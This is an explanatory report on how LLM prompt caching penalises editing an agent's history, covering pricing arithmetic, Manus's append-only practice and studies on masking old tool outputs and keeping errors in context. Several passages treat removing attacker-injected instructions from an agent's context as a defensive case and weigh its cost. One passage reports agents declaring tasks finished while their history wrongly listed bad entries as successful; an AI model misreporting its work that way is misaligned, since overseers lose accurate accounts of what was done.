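# How prefix caching discourages editing or removing content from an AI agent's context

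## How prefix caching works and what a change to the history costs

In prefix caching, also called prompt caching, a large language model provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a request and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Responses start sooner, and customers pay less for the reused text. The discount is 90 to 97.5 percent on current models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

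The discount matters most for AI agents, programs in which a language model works on a task over many steps and runs commands, reads files or searches the web between steps. Each request an agent sends repeats the previous one and adds a little new text at the end, so nearly all of it can be discounted as long as the earlier text is unchanged. Anyone who changes that text, perhaps to delete an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page, loses the discount on everything after the change.

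### The agent loop

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next. With every request, the software around the model, called the harness, has to send the full context, or history: the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's messages, the model's earlier output and the result of every tool call. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as working in a loop. The harness sends the history, and the model replies with a request to run a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the history and sends it all again. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call.

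Providers bill by the token, a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000. By the twentieth request the history is 29,000 tokens, but the harness has sent 390,000 in total because each request resends the whole history.

Real sessions are more lopsided than that. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded their own daily use of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The data cover 4,265 sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026, with 357,161 calls to a model. The agents sent 54.9 billion tokens and the models wrote 187 million, a ratio of nearly 300 to 1. In the median step, the model received 119,000 tokens of old history and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. *CacheWise* (2026), which also draws on Claude Code sessions, reports a ratio of input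 to output about 21 times that of chatbots.

In the TraceLab sessions, 95.7 percent of input tokens were cache reads. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong et al., 2026), a study of what it costs to add or remove context, cites 95.6 percent across a larger set of 8,058 sessions from the same project. Even at roughly a tenth of the normal price, cache reads made up 59.5 percent of what the TraceLab sessions cost at list prices. Without the discount, the same sessions would have cost about six times as much. The developers were computer scientists who build systems for a living, so other users may run shorter sessions, but the discount is very likely the main influence on the cost of any long agent session.

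In the same data, the context grew in 99.6 percent of Claude Code's steps and 96.6 percent of Codex's, which suggests that agents rarely drop anything. About one session in ten went through a compaction, in which the harness replaces older history with a summary, usually because the context is close to the model's limit. These figures don't prove that caching is the reason, because history would pile up in a loop like this one even if every token cost the same.

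### Why reuse stops at the first change

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with the keys of the tokens before it and mixes the earlier tokens' values into that token's representation, giving more weight to closer matches. The next layer computes its keys and values from the result. So from the second layer upward, the key and value of token 5,000 depend on all 4,999 tokens before it.

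In these models, a token can't attend to later tokens, so its keys and values don't depend on them. A harness can therefore add text at the end without invalidating anything the server has already computed. If it changes token 1,000, only the results for the first 999 tokens are still correct.

The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. A server needs them while it writes a single response, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Prefix caching keeps them after the response is finished. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the provider stores these numbers rather than the text, and a later request can use them only if the entire prefix, everything from the start up to a given point, is the same.

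Deleting a passage from the middle of the history breaks this condition for all the text after it, even though that text is unchanged. A server could in principle keep the old keys and values for the remaining text, but the deleted passage would still influence them. The commercial systems avoid this problem by requiring an exact match. Anthropic writes of Claude Code, "There is no per-file or per-segment caching."

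Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how the matching works. The developer, or the system on the developer's behalf, marks a breakpoint in the request, normally at the end. The server computes a fingerprint of everything from the first token to the breakpoint and looks for the same fingerprint among recent requests. If it finds none, it steps back one block at a time (a block is a message, a tool result or a similar unit) and tries again. The fingerprint at each position covers all the text before it, so altering a single character near the top changes every later fingerprint. Developers can cause this by accident if they put a timestamp in the instructions or use a programming language that shuffles the order of the fields when it writes out an old tool call. Tool definitions come first in the request, followed by the standing instructions and then the conversation, so changing one tool's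 description invalidates the cache for everything.

Editing old history can also make the server miss cached text that hasn't changed. Anthropic's server checks at most 20 positions when it searches backward for a cache entry. If a harness deletes something 40 positions back, the unchanged text before the deletion may still be in the cache, but the search stops before reaching it, and the customer pays to process the whole history again. The harness can prevent this by adding a breakpoint near the edit, provided that an earlier request wrote a cache entry there.

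### Prices and lifetimes

The arithmetic depends on c, the price of a cached input token as a fraction of the price of a freshly processed one. In the price lists that Yang and colleagues consulted, c is between 0.025 and 0.1. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens from Anthropic and OpenAI for a few of their late-2026 models.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached read | c | Cache write, short lifetime | Cache write, long lifetime |
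|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 0.025 | $10.00 (5 minutes) | $16.00 (1 hour) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 0.05 | $5.00 (5 minutes) | $8.00 (1 hour) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | 0.1 | $0.125 (5 minutes) | $0.20 (1 hour) |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 0.1 | $12.50 (30 minutes) | $25.00 (12 hours) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | 0.05 | $2.50 (30 minutes) | $5.00 (12 hours) |

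Instead of the ordinary input price, both companies charge a higher price for text written to the cache. It is 1.25 times the ordinary price for the short lifetime, and 2 times (Anthropic) or 2.5 times (OpenAI) for the long one. An agent that keeps working rarely needs the long lifetime, because each use of a cached prefix restarts the short one at no charge. Anthropic's short lifetime is five minutes, counted from the start of a request, so if the model takes four minutes to answer, the harness has about one minute left to send the next request.

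Google's caching arrangement differs, according to *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026). Google offers an automatic cache with no promised saving, and a separate cache with a guaranteed discount, which developers create and refer to by name. The paper compared the bills for web-research agents with and without caching, using models that were current at the start of 2026. Caching cut the bill by 28 to 41 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by about 78 to 81 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

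Another of their results suggests that editing history is not always expensive. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, caching only the standing instructions and reprocessing the whole conversation at every step cut costs by 78.5 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for caching everything. The instructions in that experiment were 10,000 tokens long and the conversations added comparatively little, so a harness could have rewritten the conversation at each step at no extra cost. With 119,000 tokens of history, as in the median TraceLab step, reprocessing the conversation would cost much more than reading it from the cache.

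The discount also disappears when an agent sits idle, even if its history is unchanged. *TokTier* (2026) breaks down the TraceLab data by the length of the pause before each step. After a pause of less than a minute, 96 percent of the average step's input came from the cache. The share was 70 percent after 5 to 15 minutes, 58 percent after 15 minutes to an hour, and 17 percent after more than an hour. A cache is called warm while the stored computation is available and cold once it has expired.

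When the cache is cold, editing the history loses no discount, because the next request will be billed at full price for the whole history anyway. Deleting something first makes that request cheaper. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses occur between the agent's final output and the user's next message, because people take time to read, think and type. A person who comes back after lunch, reads the transcript and cuts a bad passage will therefore usually pay nothing extra, while a monitoring program that removes the same passage thirty seconds after it arrives, with the agent still running, will incur nearly the full extra charge.

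### Three ways to undo something

Suppose someone wants to remove a passage from a history, such as a wrong assumption, a misleading file, or an injected instruction. Let P be the length of the text before the passage, B the length of the passage itself, and S the length of the text after it, the suffix. The three ways to deal with the passage differ in how much the next request costs.

An added correction is a new message at the end of the history which states that something earlier is wrong or void. Everything before the message still matches the cache, so only the message itself needs to be processed. However, the bad passage remains in the model's input at every step.

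Removal means deleting or blanking the passage and keeping what follows. P still comes from the cache, but the server has to process all of S again. Replacing the passage with a short placeholder has the same effect, since the text no longer matches the cached version from that point on.

A rewind cuts the history back to before the passage and discards everything after that point. The remaining history is an exact prefix of earlier requests. Because those requests kept reading it, it is still cached even if the agent passed that point long ago. Anthropic recommends rewinding in Claude Code to abandon a wrong path altogether, because rewinding returns to a prefix the server already holds, whereas compaction has to build a new one.

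In this example, P is 100,000 tokens, B is 1,000, S is 5,000 and the correction is 100. The table shows the cost of the next request, where one unit is the cost of an uncached input token and each token written to the cache costs 1.25 units.

| What the harness does | Next request at c = 0.1 | Next request at c = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the passage alone | 10,600 | 2,650 |
| Adds a correction | 10,725 | 2,775 |
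| Removes the passage | 16,250 | 8,750 |
| Rewinds to before it | 10,000 | 2,500 |

Rewinding is the cheapest option in the table, cheaper even than leaving the history unchanged. Only removal from the middle incurs the caching penalty. But the table doesn't include the cost of redoing the work that a rewind discards. Output tokens cost five times as much as fresh input on the models listed above, so if the model generated 1,000 of the 5,000 discarded tokens, regenerating them costs about 5,000 units, and the tools have to run again as well. Rewinding also doesn't undo actions outside the context, such as an email the agent has already sent. Removing a passage from the middle keeps the later work, but if the bad passage influenced that work, the later text may repeat its content in other words.

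The advice developers receive is consistent with this pricing. OpenAI tells them to "append new messages rather than rewriting earlier turns." OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, advises customers to keep their harnesses append-only when using Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also introduced a workaround for one common kind of deletion with that model. Harnesses often insert a reminder meant for a single turn, and they used to delete it from the history on the next request, which broke the cache. According to OpenRouter, the developer can now mark such a message to expire. The harness keeps sending it word for word, so the prefix still matches, but after one turn the message is no longer visible to the model. This works for system messages that a developer knew in advance would be temporary, but not for a poisoned web page that the agent read twenty steps ago.

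### When a removal pays for itself

Removal has a cost now and a saving later, since a shorter history is cheaper to read at every remaining step. Yang and colleagues give a rule for when the saving wins. Let R be the number of requests still to come. If the passage stays, each of them reads its B tokens at the cached price, which adds up to R·c·B. If the harness removes the passage, the S tokens behind it lose their discount once. Each costs 1 where it would have cost c, an extra (1 − c)·S in all. After that single request the suffix is in the cache again, behind its new prefix. Removal therefore saves money when

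R·c·B > (1 − c)·S

or, solved for the number of requests,

R > ((1 − c) / c) · (S / B).

Their worked example has B = 1,000 and S = 5,000, so S/B is 5. At c = 0.1, the first factor is 9 and the removal breaks even after 45 more requests. Breaking even takes 95 requests at c = 0.05 and 195 at c = 0.025. Without a discount (c = 1), the right-hand side is zero and every removal saves money from the first request.

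These figures slightly favor removal because they are based on the ordinary input price for the reprocessed suffix. If the harness writes the suffix back into the cache at 1.25 times that price, (1 − c) becomes (1.25 − c), and the example needs 58 requests at c = 0.1 and 245 at c = 0.025.

Few sessions last that long. The median TraceLab session had one step that a user started and 15 that followed from tool results. Even at the 90th percentile, only 135 steps followed from tool results. At c = 0.025, a harness that deletes 1,000 tokens with 5,000 behind them will therefore lose money in the great majority of sessions. There is no way to know beforehand which sessions will be exceptions, because R is always a guess.

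A deeper discount on cached reads makes removal harder to justify, mainly because it reduces what a shorter history saves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both charge $10 per million tokens of fresh input, but cached reads cost $1.00 per million tokens on Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1. With cache writes at 1.25 times the fresh input price, the one-time cost of the removal in the example rises only from 5.8 cents to 6.1 cents, while the saving on each later request falls from 0.1 cents to 0.025 cents.

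The ratio S/B can outweigh all of this. If an agent has just read a 20,000-token log file and only 1,000 tokens follow it, removing the file pays for itself within two or three requests, even at c = 0.025. Large, recent and useless material is therefore worth deleting on cost alone, unless the agent later tries to retrieve it. The rule assumes that removal doesn't change the agent's later steps, but in more than 20,000 runs by Yang and colleagues, agents often responded to missing information by taking more steps.

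By contrast, injected instructions tend to be short, and someone may notice them only after the agent has done much more work. At c = 0.025, removing a 200-token instruction followed by 50,000 tokens would break even only after 9,750 requests, so in practice it would never save money.

But that rule is the wrong test for a removal made for safety, because it compares only token costs and leaves out what the agent might do if the instruction stays in its context. Such a removal doesn't have to save money, so the sensible question is how much it costs. On Claude Fable 5.2, reprocessing those 50,000 tokens costs 50 cents, whereas reading them from the cache would have cost one cent. The response also starts later, and the reprocessed tokens count against the customer's rate limit, which Anthropic doesn't apply to cache reads.

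A cost of 49 cents is not much of an obstacle to removing an attacker's instructions once, but the cost of routine editing is. Changing something near the start of a 119,000-token history would cost about $1.17 extra on the same model. Doing so at each of 100 steps would add $117 to the cost of the session, compared with an average total of $9.70 for a TraceLab session.

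## Manus: a history that is only added to, with the errors left in

Yichao Ji, co-founder and chief scientist of the agent company Manus, gave the append-only style its first influential statement in a July 2025 blog post, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. Ji advises developers to add new text at the end of an agent's history and leave the old text unchanged, including the agent's failed actions. There is strong evidence that append-only histories save money, but mixed evidence that agents benefit from keeping their errors in context.

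### What Manus does

Manus runs a general-purpose agent on a virtual machine, where it can browse the web, run commands and write files. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and the agent reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes. Because most of the bill is for input, Ji calls the cache hit rate (the share of input that comes from the cache) "the single most important metric for a production-stage AI agent." When Ji wrote this, Claude Sonnet's cached input cost a tenth as much as fresh input.

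Most of Ji's rules, such as keeping the opening of the request fixed, follow from the need for an exact match. So does the way Manus restricts its agent's tools. Deleting a tool's definition would break the cache, and it can also confuse the model, because the history still contains calls to a tool that no longer has a definition. Manus therefore leaves all the definitions in place and blocks tools while the model is writing its reply. The model assigns a score to every possible next token, and software can rule out the tokens that would begin a forbidden call. Manus also gives related tools names with the same beginning, such as "browser_" or "shell_". The harness can write that beginning into the reply itself, so the model can only choose a tool from that group. These restrictions take effect immediately and leave the cache intact.

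Manus also adds new text where another design might edit earlier text. On complex tasks, the agent keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites the list as it works. Each new version goes at the end of the history, where Ji expects it to influence the model more than a plan written 40 steps earlier.

The append-only rule has exceptions. Ji's post allows the harness to drop the contents of a web page if it keeps the address, since the agent can fetch the page again. ZenML's *Context Engineering for Production AI Agents at Scale* (2025), a summary of a later webinar with Ji, describes a more systematic procedure. As the history nears the length at which the model's performance starts to decline, typically 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, the harness shortens the oldest half of the tool calls. It writes a summary only when further shortening saves little. Each batch of changes breaks the cache once,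 however much it removes, so working in large batches reduces the expense.

### Two separate arguments

Ji's case for an append-only history is mainly about cost and speed, but the section on errors, headed "Keep the Wrong Stuff In", doesn't mention cost. Ji argues there that leaving a failed action and the resulting error message in the context makes the model less likely to try something similar. Erasing the failure removes evidence, and without evidence, Ji writes, "the model can't adapt".

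The cost argument applies to all earlier text, regardless of its content, and would no longer hold if providers charged the same price for all input. The learning argument would still hold, but it covers only failures the model can learn from, so it gives no reason to keep an attacker's instruction in the history.

Ji supports the learning argument with Manus's experience and gives no measurements. Elsewhere in the post, Ji warns that language models imitate patterns in their context, and that an agent reviewing 20 résumés can fall into repeating the same actions because the history is full of them. Manus counters this by slightly varying the wording and format of actions and results. But if models copy their earlier actions, they might also copy their earlier mistakes, which would be a reason not to leave errors in the context.

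### What the cache is worth

Lumer and colleagues, whose January 2026 paper cites Ji's post, tested web-research agents on questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. They ran more than 500 sessions on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching strategy. Each session cached nothing, everything, only the standing instructions, or everything except tool results. To end the cached portion at a chosen point, they inserted a random identifier there, so that the text after it could not match an earlier request.

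With the strategy rated best for each model, caching cut costs by 41 to 80 percent, and the savings grew with the length of the standing instructions. With 50,000 tokens of instructions, the median cost of a session on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 66.7 cents to 8 cents.

Lumer and colleagues recommend caching the standing instructions and leaving tool results uncached, reasoning that other sessions will not reuse those results. If developers followed this advice, editing old tool results would carry no caching penalty. But the evidence is thin and comes mainly from response times on GPT-4o, the oldest model tested. Compared with no caching, GPT-4o started responding 9 percent later when everything was cached and 28 percent sooner when tool results were left out. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the choice made little difference, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro leaving out tool results reduced the cost saving from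 38 to 28 percent. For long coding sessions, in which most of the input is history, caching everything, as Ji advises, is also cheaper.

### When an edit counts as a bug

The cost argument has also shaped what developers consider a bug. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched almost 149,000 accepted code changes from ten popular open-source agent projects for fixes to caching problems. They found 120 and sorted the problems by cause.

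| Cause | Defects | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model-name gating | 37 | A fixed list of model names leaves caching off for a new or renamed model |
| Usage miscount | 23 | Caching works, but the software reports the cached tokens incorrectly |
| Prefix reassembly | 15 | The harness rebuilds the opening in a different order on each call |
| Volatile value | 13 | A timestamp or random identifier sits in the cached part |
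| Nondeterministic serialization | 10 | The harness writes out identical content in different ways |
| Incompatible marker | 10 | The provider rejects the format of the cache marker |
| Cross-turn mutation | 9 | A change between turns rewrites text that an earlier turn cached |
| Misplaced marker | 3 | The cache marker sits on a message that changes |

Changes to earlier history count as defects, called "cross-turn mutation". In one case, the agent OpenClaw removed old images from the conversation after three turns, which rewrote text already in the cache. Developers repaired all nine cases with a guard that stops later turns from rewriting cached text.

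The researchers identified defects only through accepted repairs, so it means little that all nine were repaired. Their sample would exclude any edit that developers considered worth its cost, and their classification has no category for such an edit. It is more informative that the developers made each repair by protecting the cached text from later changes.

Of the 120 defects, 108 produced no error message, and most of those showed up only as higher bills or slower responses. Zhang and colleagues built a program, CacheLint, to look for such defects. It can't detect cross-turn mutation, because it examines one place in the code at a time and doesn't compare requests from different turns. For now, this kind of check won't flag a harness that deletes injected text, although a developer who looks into the bill might notice the problem.

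### A full history against a curated one

Saving money on a history isn't worthwhile if the agent fails more often with it. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) compared full histories with curated ones on a task in which an agent follows a chain of files and reports the sum of the numbers in them. Each file contains one number and the name of the next file. In the curated version, a program rebuilt the context every five steps to include a compact account of the run, with a running total, and the last five steps in full.

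On chains of 60 files, caching reduced the cost of the full history from $2.03 to $0.374 per run. The curated version cost $0.66 even with caching, because the server had to process new text after each rebuild. With caching, one of three runs succeeded using the full history, and all three succeeded using the curated version. In a larger comparison without caching, 6 of 10 runs succeeded with the full history and 8 of 10 with the curated one. These samples are too small to establish a difference in reliability at that length.

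On chains of 120 files, the agent succeeded in 8 of 30 runs with the full history and in all 30 with the curated version. It also succeeded in all 30 when Pakhomov and Nijkamp kept the full history and told the agent to write a short note at each step. With caching, the runs with notes cost $0.97 each, compared with $1.59 for the curated version. Like Manus's to-do list, the notes put the important information at the end of the history without changing anything earlier.

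Further tests showed that the higher success rate came from the running total. Agents given the full history plus the curated account succeeded in 10 of 10 runs, so the old text did no visible harm when the total was also available. Agents given a curated account without totals succeeded in only 4 of 10.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of leaving errors in the context. Some rounds included artificial tool failures, but removing them raised the number of successes with the full history only from 7 to 8 out of 30. The agents struggled to maintain a sum over a long history, whether or not it contained failures.

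### Do models learn from errors they can see?

If Ji's argument about learning is right, a model should be less likely to repeat a failed action when the failure is in its context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite, on average, across six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan prepared situations in which a particular tool call would fail, then measured how likely each model was to write that call before and after the history recorded the failure. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

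Most of the increase came from the text of the failed call itself. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83 percent of the increase remained. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Deleting the failure and trying again produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the ordinary history, because it gave the model the same input that had led to the mistake. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong worked best, removing 76 percent of the increase.

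These models are far smaller than those used in commercial agents, and within each model family the larger model was less prone to copying. Gumaan therefore refutes Ji's claim only for very small models. The experiment also shows that deleting a failure can lead the model to repeat it if nothing else in the context changes.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They paused it partway through household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and inserted one to three failed actions, with their error messages, that changed nothing in the simulated house. The success rate fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, 1.9 to 3.8 points more than with neutral text of the same length. With three failures, neutral text alone caused a drop about two-thirds as large, so much of the harm came from making the history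 longer.

They also tried removing the model's own failures. Deleting one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The two results come from different sets of runs, and deletion also shortens the history, so they don't show how much of the gain came from removing the errors themselves.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of earlier errors in conversations without tools. Models looked up numbers and kept a running sum over many turns, and the researchers replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

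Reasoning gave less protection in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 reasoning models on difficult problems presented with one or two incorrect solutions. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percent. On a selection of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one incorrect solution reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5 to 81.7 percent and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, from 51.9 to 18.8 percent. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. On an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new attempts resembled the incorrect solution in structure.

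The two results probably differ because the tasks differ. A model keeping a running sum can recalculate it, but a model shown an incorrect solution to the problem it is solving may imitate that solution's approach.

Mistakes that nobody points out are also harmful. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in conversations without any sign that they were wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then performed 38 percent worse in mathematics and 40 percent worse in coding. Ji's advice concerns mistakes that are followed by an error message, but an agent that misreads a file or adopts a false assumption doesn't get one.

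### When keeping an error helps

Failures are useful when they contain information that the agent would otherwise lack. In *LEAF* (2026), AI agents controlling robots retried 57 tasks they had failed. They completed 14 with no memory of the earlier attempts, 22 with the earlier camera images, 29 with the robot's earlier motion readings, and 36 with the full history. A robot that has just dropped a cube two centimeters to the left can use that measurement on its next attempt, whereas a rejected command in ALFWorld gives the model much less information.

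A record of errors also matters when the errors have changed something outside the context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. They saved the exact state in 319 such cases, edited the history in different ways, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each one. The score was the share of the next few entries that were correct at the end.

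| What the history contained | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| The error, unedited | 50% |
| The error and a neutral note | 51% |
| The error and a note identifying it and giving the correct value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

Removing the error from the history did more harm than leaving it in, because the grid still contained the wrong value and the record no longer showed it. A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with a shared database. When a change to the database had not taken effect, agents completed 45 percent of tasks if the history showed a failure and 28 percent if it showed success. When the change had taken effect, they completed 38 percent if the history showed a failure and 49 percent if it showed success.

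This supports keeping an accurate record more than it supports Ji's claim that models learn from seeing their errors. The error was visible in the first three rows of the table, and scores rose only when the note supplied the correct value. In a follow-up, a note that identified the mistake without giving the answer had no clear effect. Pakhomov and colleagues also did not test deleting the error without replacing it.

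In the runs these situations came from, agents often overlooked errors in plain view. They declared the task finished in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of those, the grid still contained a wrong value that the history listed as successfully entered.

The experiments suggest keeping a failure when it left something to repair or contains a measurement the next attempt can use. They suggest removing it when it changed nothing and the history already contains several like it, especially if the model is small. Incorrect reasoning about a problem the agent still has to solve is also a good candidate for removal, since explicitly labeling it as wrong doesn't stop models from following it.

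Replacing a failed call with one of Gumaan's short descriptions keeps the information but removes the text that the model might copy. Almost none of the cache is lost if the harness does this before sending the next request, because the failed call is still new text and everything already in the cache will still match.

With injected instructions, it matters more to distinguish the text from its effects than to follow the general advice to keep errors. For example, an agent might read a planted instruction and change a configuration file because of it. None of these experiments gives a reason to keep the instruction, but the results from the planning grid suggest that the history should still accurately record that the agent changed the file.

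## Removing old tool outputs in more than 20,000 coding-agent runs

Most of a coding agent's history consists of tool outputs, such as files it has read, search results and test logs. They are usually accurate and harmless, but the customer pays for the model to reread them at every step. Yang and colleagues at Huawei tested whether removing old outputs saves money. At current prices it usually doesn't, partly because removal breaks the cache and partly because agents try to retrieve the removed information. It often would save money if cached tokens weren't discounted.

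### How the experiments worked

The main removal experiment used 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with hidden tests that check whether a fix works. Across all their experiments, Yang and colleagues ran seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families on their own servers. Most of the removal runs used mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source harness.

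For each run they counted the fresh input tokens (U), the cached input tokens (C) and the output tokens (O). With the price of a fresh input token as the unit, and p as the price of an output token, the cost is

cost = U + c·C + p·O.

They usually set p to 4. Keeping the three counts separate let them calculate what the same run would have cost at any cache price. They focused on c = 0.1 and c = 1, or no discount.

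When several versions of an experiment run side by side on one server, one run can reuse a prefix that another has just computed, and so appear to cost less than it would alone. Yang and colleagues therefore counted input as cached only if it matched the beginning of the same run's previous request.

The correction mattered in a companion experiment that added text instead of removing it. Agents received up to 1,000 lines of relevant code at the start of each task. On one set of tasks, this raised costs by 8 percent according to the raw cache counts, but by 36 percent according to the corrected counts. The added code reduced reading and searching by 18 to 34 percent in the main experiments, but it didn't measurably increase the number of successful repairs. The model also had to reread the code at every step until the harness removed it.

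Before each main test, the researchers recorded the tasks, hypotheses and decision rules in dated internal logs, though not in a public registry. They also reported the tests that failed.

### The policies

Yang and colleagues compared an untouched history with six ways of shortening it.

| Policy | When the harness edits the history | What it puts in place of old text |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling masking | At every step, once there are more than ten tool outputs | A one-line placeholder for each output except the latest ten |
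| Batched masking | When 20 unmasked outputs have accumulated | Placeholders for the oldest ten |
| Break-even masking | When the expected saving exceeds the cost of reprocessing the suffix | Placeholders for all but the latest ten |
| Summarization | When 31 steps have accumulated | A model's summary of everything before the latest ten steps |
| Reflection | Two steps after a tool output of more than 500 tokens | A shorter version written by a model |
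| Digests | On the same schedule as batched masking | Key lines chosen by fixed rules, such as file paths, search hits and test results |

Rolling masking was a recommended method. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that it was consistently the cheapest option tested and solved about as many tasks as summarization (54.8 percent against 53.8 percent with one large Qwen model). Reflection imitates AgentDiet, a system described in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025). AgentDiet can use a cheaper model to rewrite outputs, and it skips short ones because rewriting them might cost more than it saves.

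Break-even masking applies the rule given earlier, R·c·B > (1 − c)·S, so the harness has to estimate R, the number of requests still to come. In the main experiment, it set R to the number of steps left in an assumed 59-step run, with a minimum of 25 unless the run was close to its 250-step limit.

### Results with and without a cache discount

The table shows the cost of five policies on the 201 tasks, relative to leaving the history unedited. Yang and colleagues tested digests separately on other tasks.

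| Policy | Qwen3.6-27B, c = 0.1 | Qwen3.6-27B, c = 1 | Qwen3-Coder, c = 0.1 | Qwen3-Coder, c = 1 | Qwen3.8-27B, c = 0.1 | Qwen3.8-27B, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling masking | +116% | −19% | +87% | −25% | +76% | −24% |
| Batched masking | +5% | −22% | +12% | −4% | −14% | −33% |
| Break-even masking | +3% | −26% | +2% | −21% | +7% | −21% |
| Summarization | +22% | −14% | +28% | +3% | −19% | −53% |
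| Reflection | +36% | +4% | +31% | +7% | +29% | +2% |

The break-even rule explains why rolling masking does so badly when cached tokens are cheap. Each time the harness masks an output, ten newer ones follow it in the context. If the outputs are about equally long, S is at least ten times B, and the removal needs at least 90 more requests to recover its cost at c = 0.1, or 390 at c = 0.025. Unmodified runs of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 52 commands on a similar set of tasks, so these removals almost never recovered their cost, and the harness made another one at every step.

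In a pilot on 80 tasks, the share of input read from the cache fell from 82 to 38 percent with rolling masking but stayed at 82 percent with batched masking. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on a different method of shortening histories, describes one run in which masking cut the share from 84 to 23 percent.

Cost is linear in c, so the results at two prices determine the price at which a policy breaks even. Rolling masking broke even at c = 0.55 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.47 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.38 for Qwen3.8-27B. Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices, between 0.025 and 0.1, are far below all three. Yang and colleagues also tried to predict the break-even price from the length of the outputs and the number of requests remaining. Their prediction was close for Qwen3-Coder but much too low for the other two models, because it left out the extra steps that agents take after a removal.

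The reversal also appeared in SWE-agent, a fuller harness with rolling masking built in. There, the policy raised the cost of running Qwen3.6-27B by 101 percent at c = 0.1 and lowered it by 29 percent at c = 1. With GLM-4.7-Flash, it raised the cost by 38 percent at c = 0.1 and lowered it by 36 percent at c = 1. With Gemma-4, it raised the cost by 56 percent at c = 0.1, but the saving at c = 1 was too uncertain to confirm.

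A separate group reached a similar result with another model. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 9,400 times in two harnesses and deleted varying amounts of reasoning, tool output or both. In 42 of the comparisons with an untouched history, the harness waited two steps before deleting anything. Deletion was cheaper in 26 of the 42 if all input tokens had the same price. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, deletion was never cheaper, and it was significantly more expensive in 26 of the 42.

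Deleting old text seldom made these agents less successful. With the two-step delay, 37 of the 42 comparisons showed no significant loss in the number of tasks solved. Yang and colleagues found that break-even masking changed the success rate of two Qwen models by at most 5 percentage points. Much of the history was therefore unnecessary, and dropping it would have made sense at c = 1, but the cache discount made it cheaper to keep.

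### Separating the broken cache from the agent's reaction

Masking old tool outputs can make a run cost more because the server reprocesses text, or because the agent behaves differently without them. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues took the recorded runs without masking and rebuilt every request as a masking policy would have sent it. The agent's actions stayed as recorded, so any change in cost came from lost cache hits and shorter prompts. They attributed the difference in cost between these rebuilt runs and the real masked runs to changes in the agent's behavior.

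The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B at c = 0.1, on 201 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 115 in SWE-agent.

| Harness and policy | Total change in cost | With actions fixed | Agent's reaction | Extra steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, rolling | +116% | +90% | +26% | 5.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent, batched | +4.9% | −3.4% | +8.2% | 2.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent, break-even | +2.8% | −3.7% | +6.5% | 2.7 |
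| SWE-agent, rolling | +101% | +52% | +49% | 23.7 |
| SWE-agent, batched | +24% | −21% | +45% | 23.2 |
| SWE-agent, break-even | +9.6% | −15% | +25% | 23.4 |

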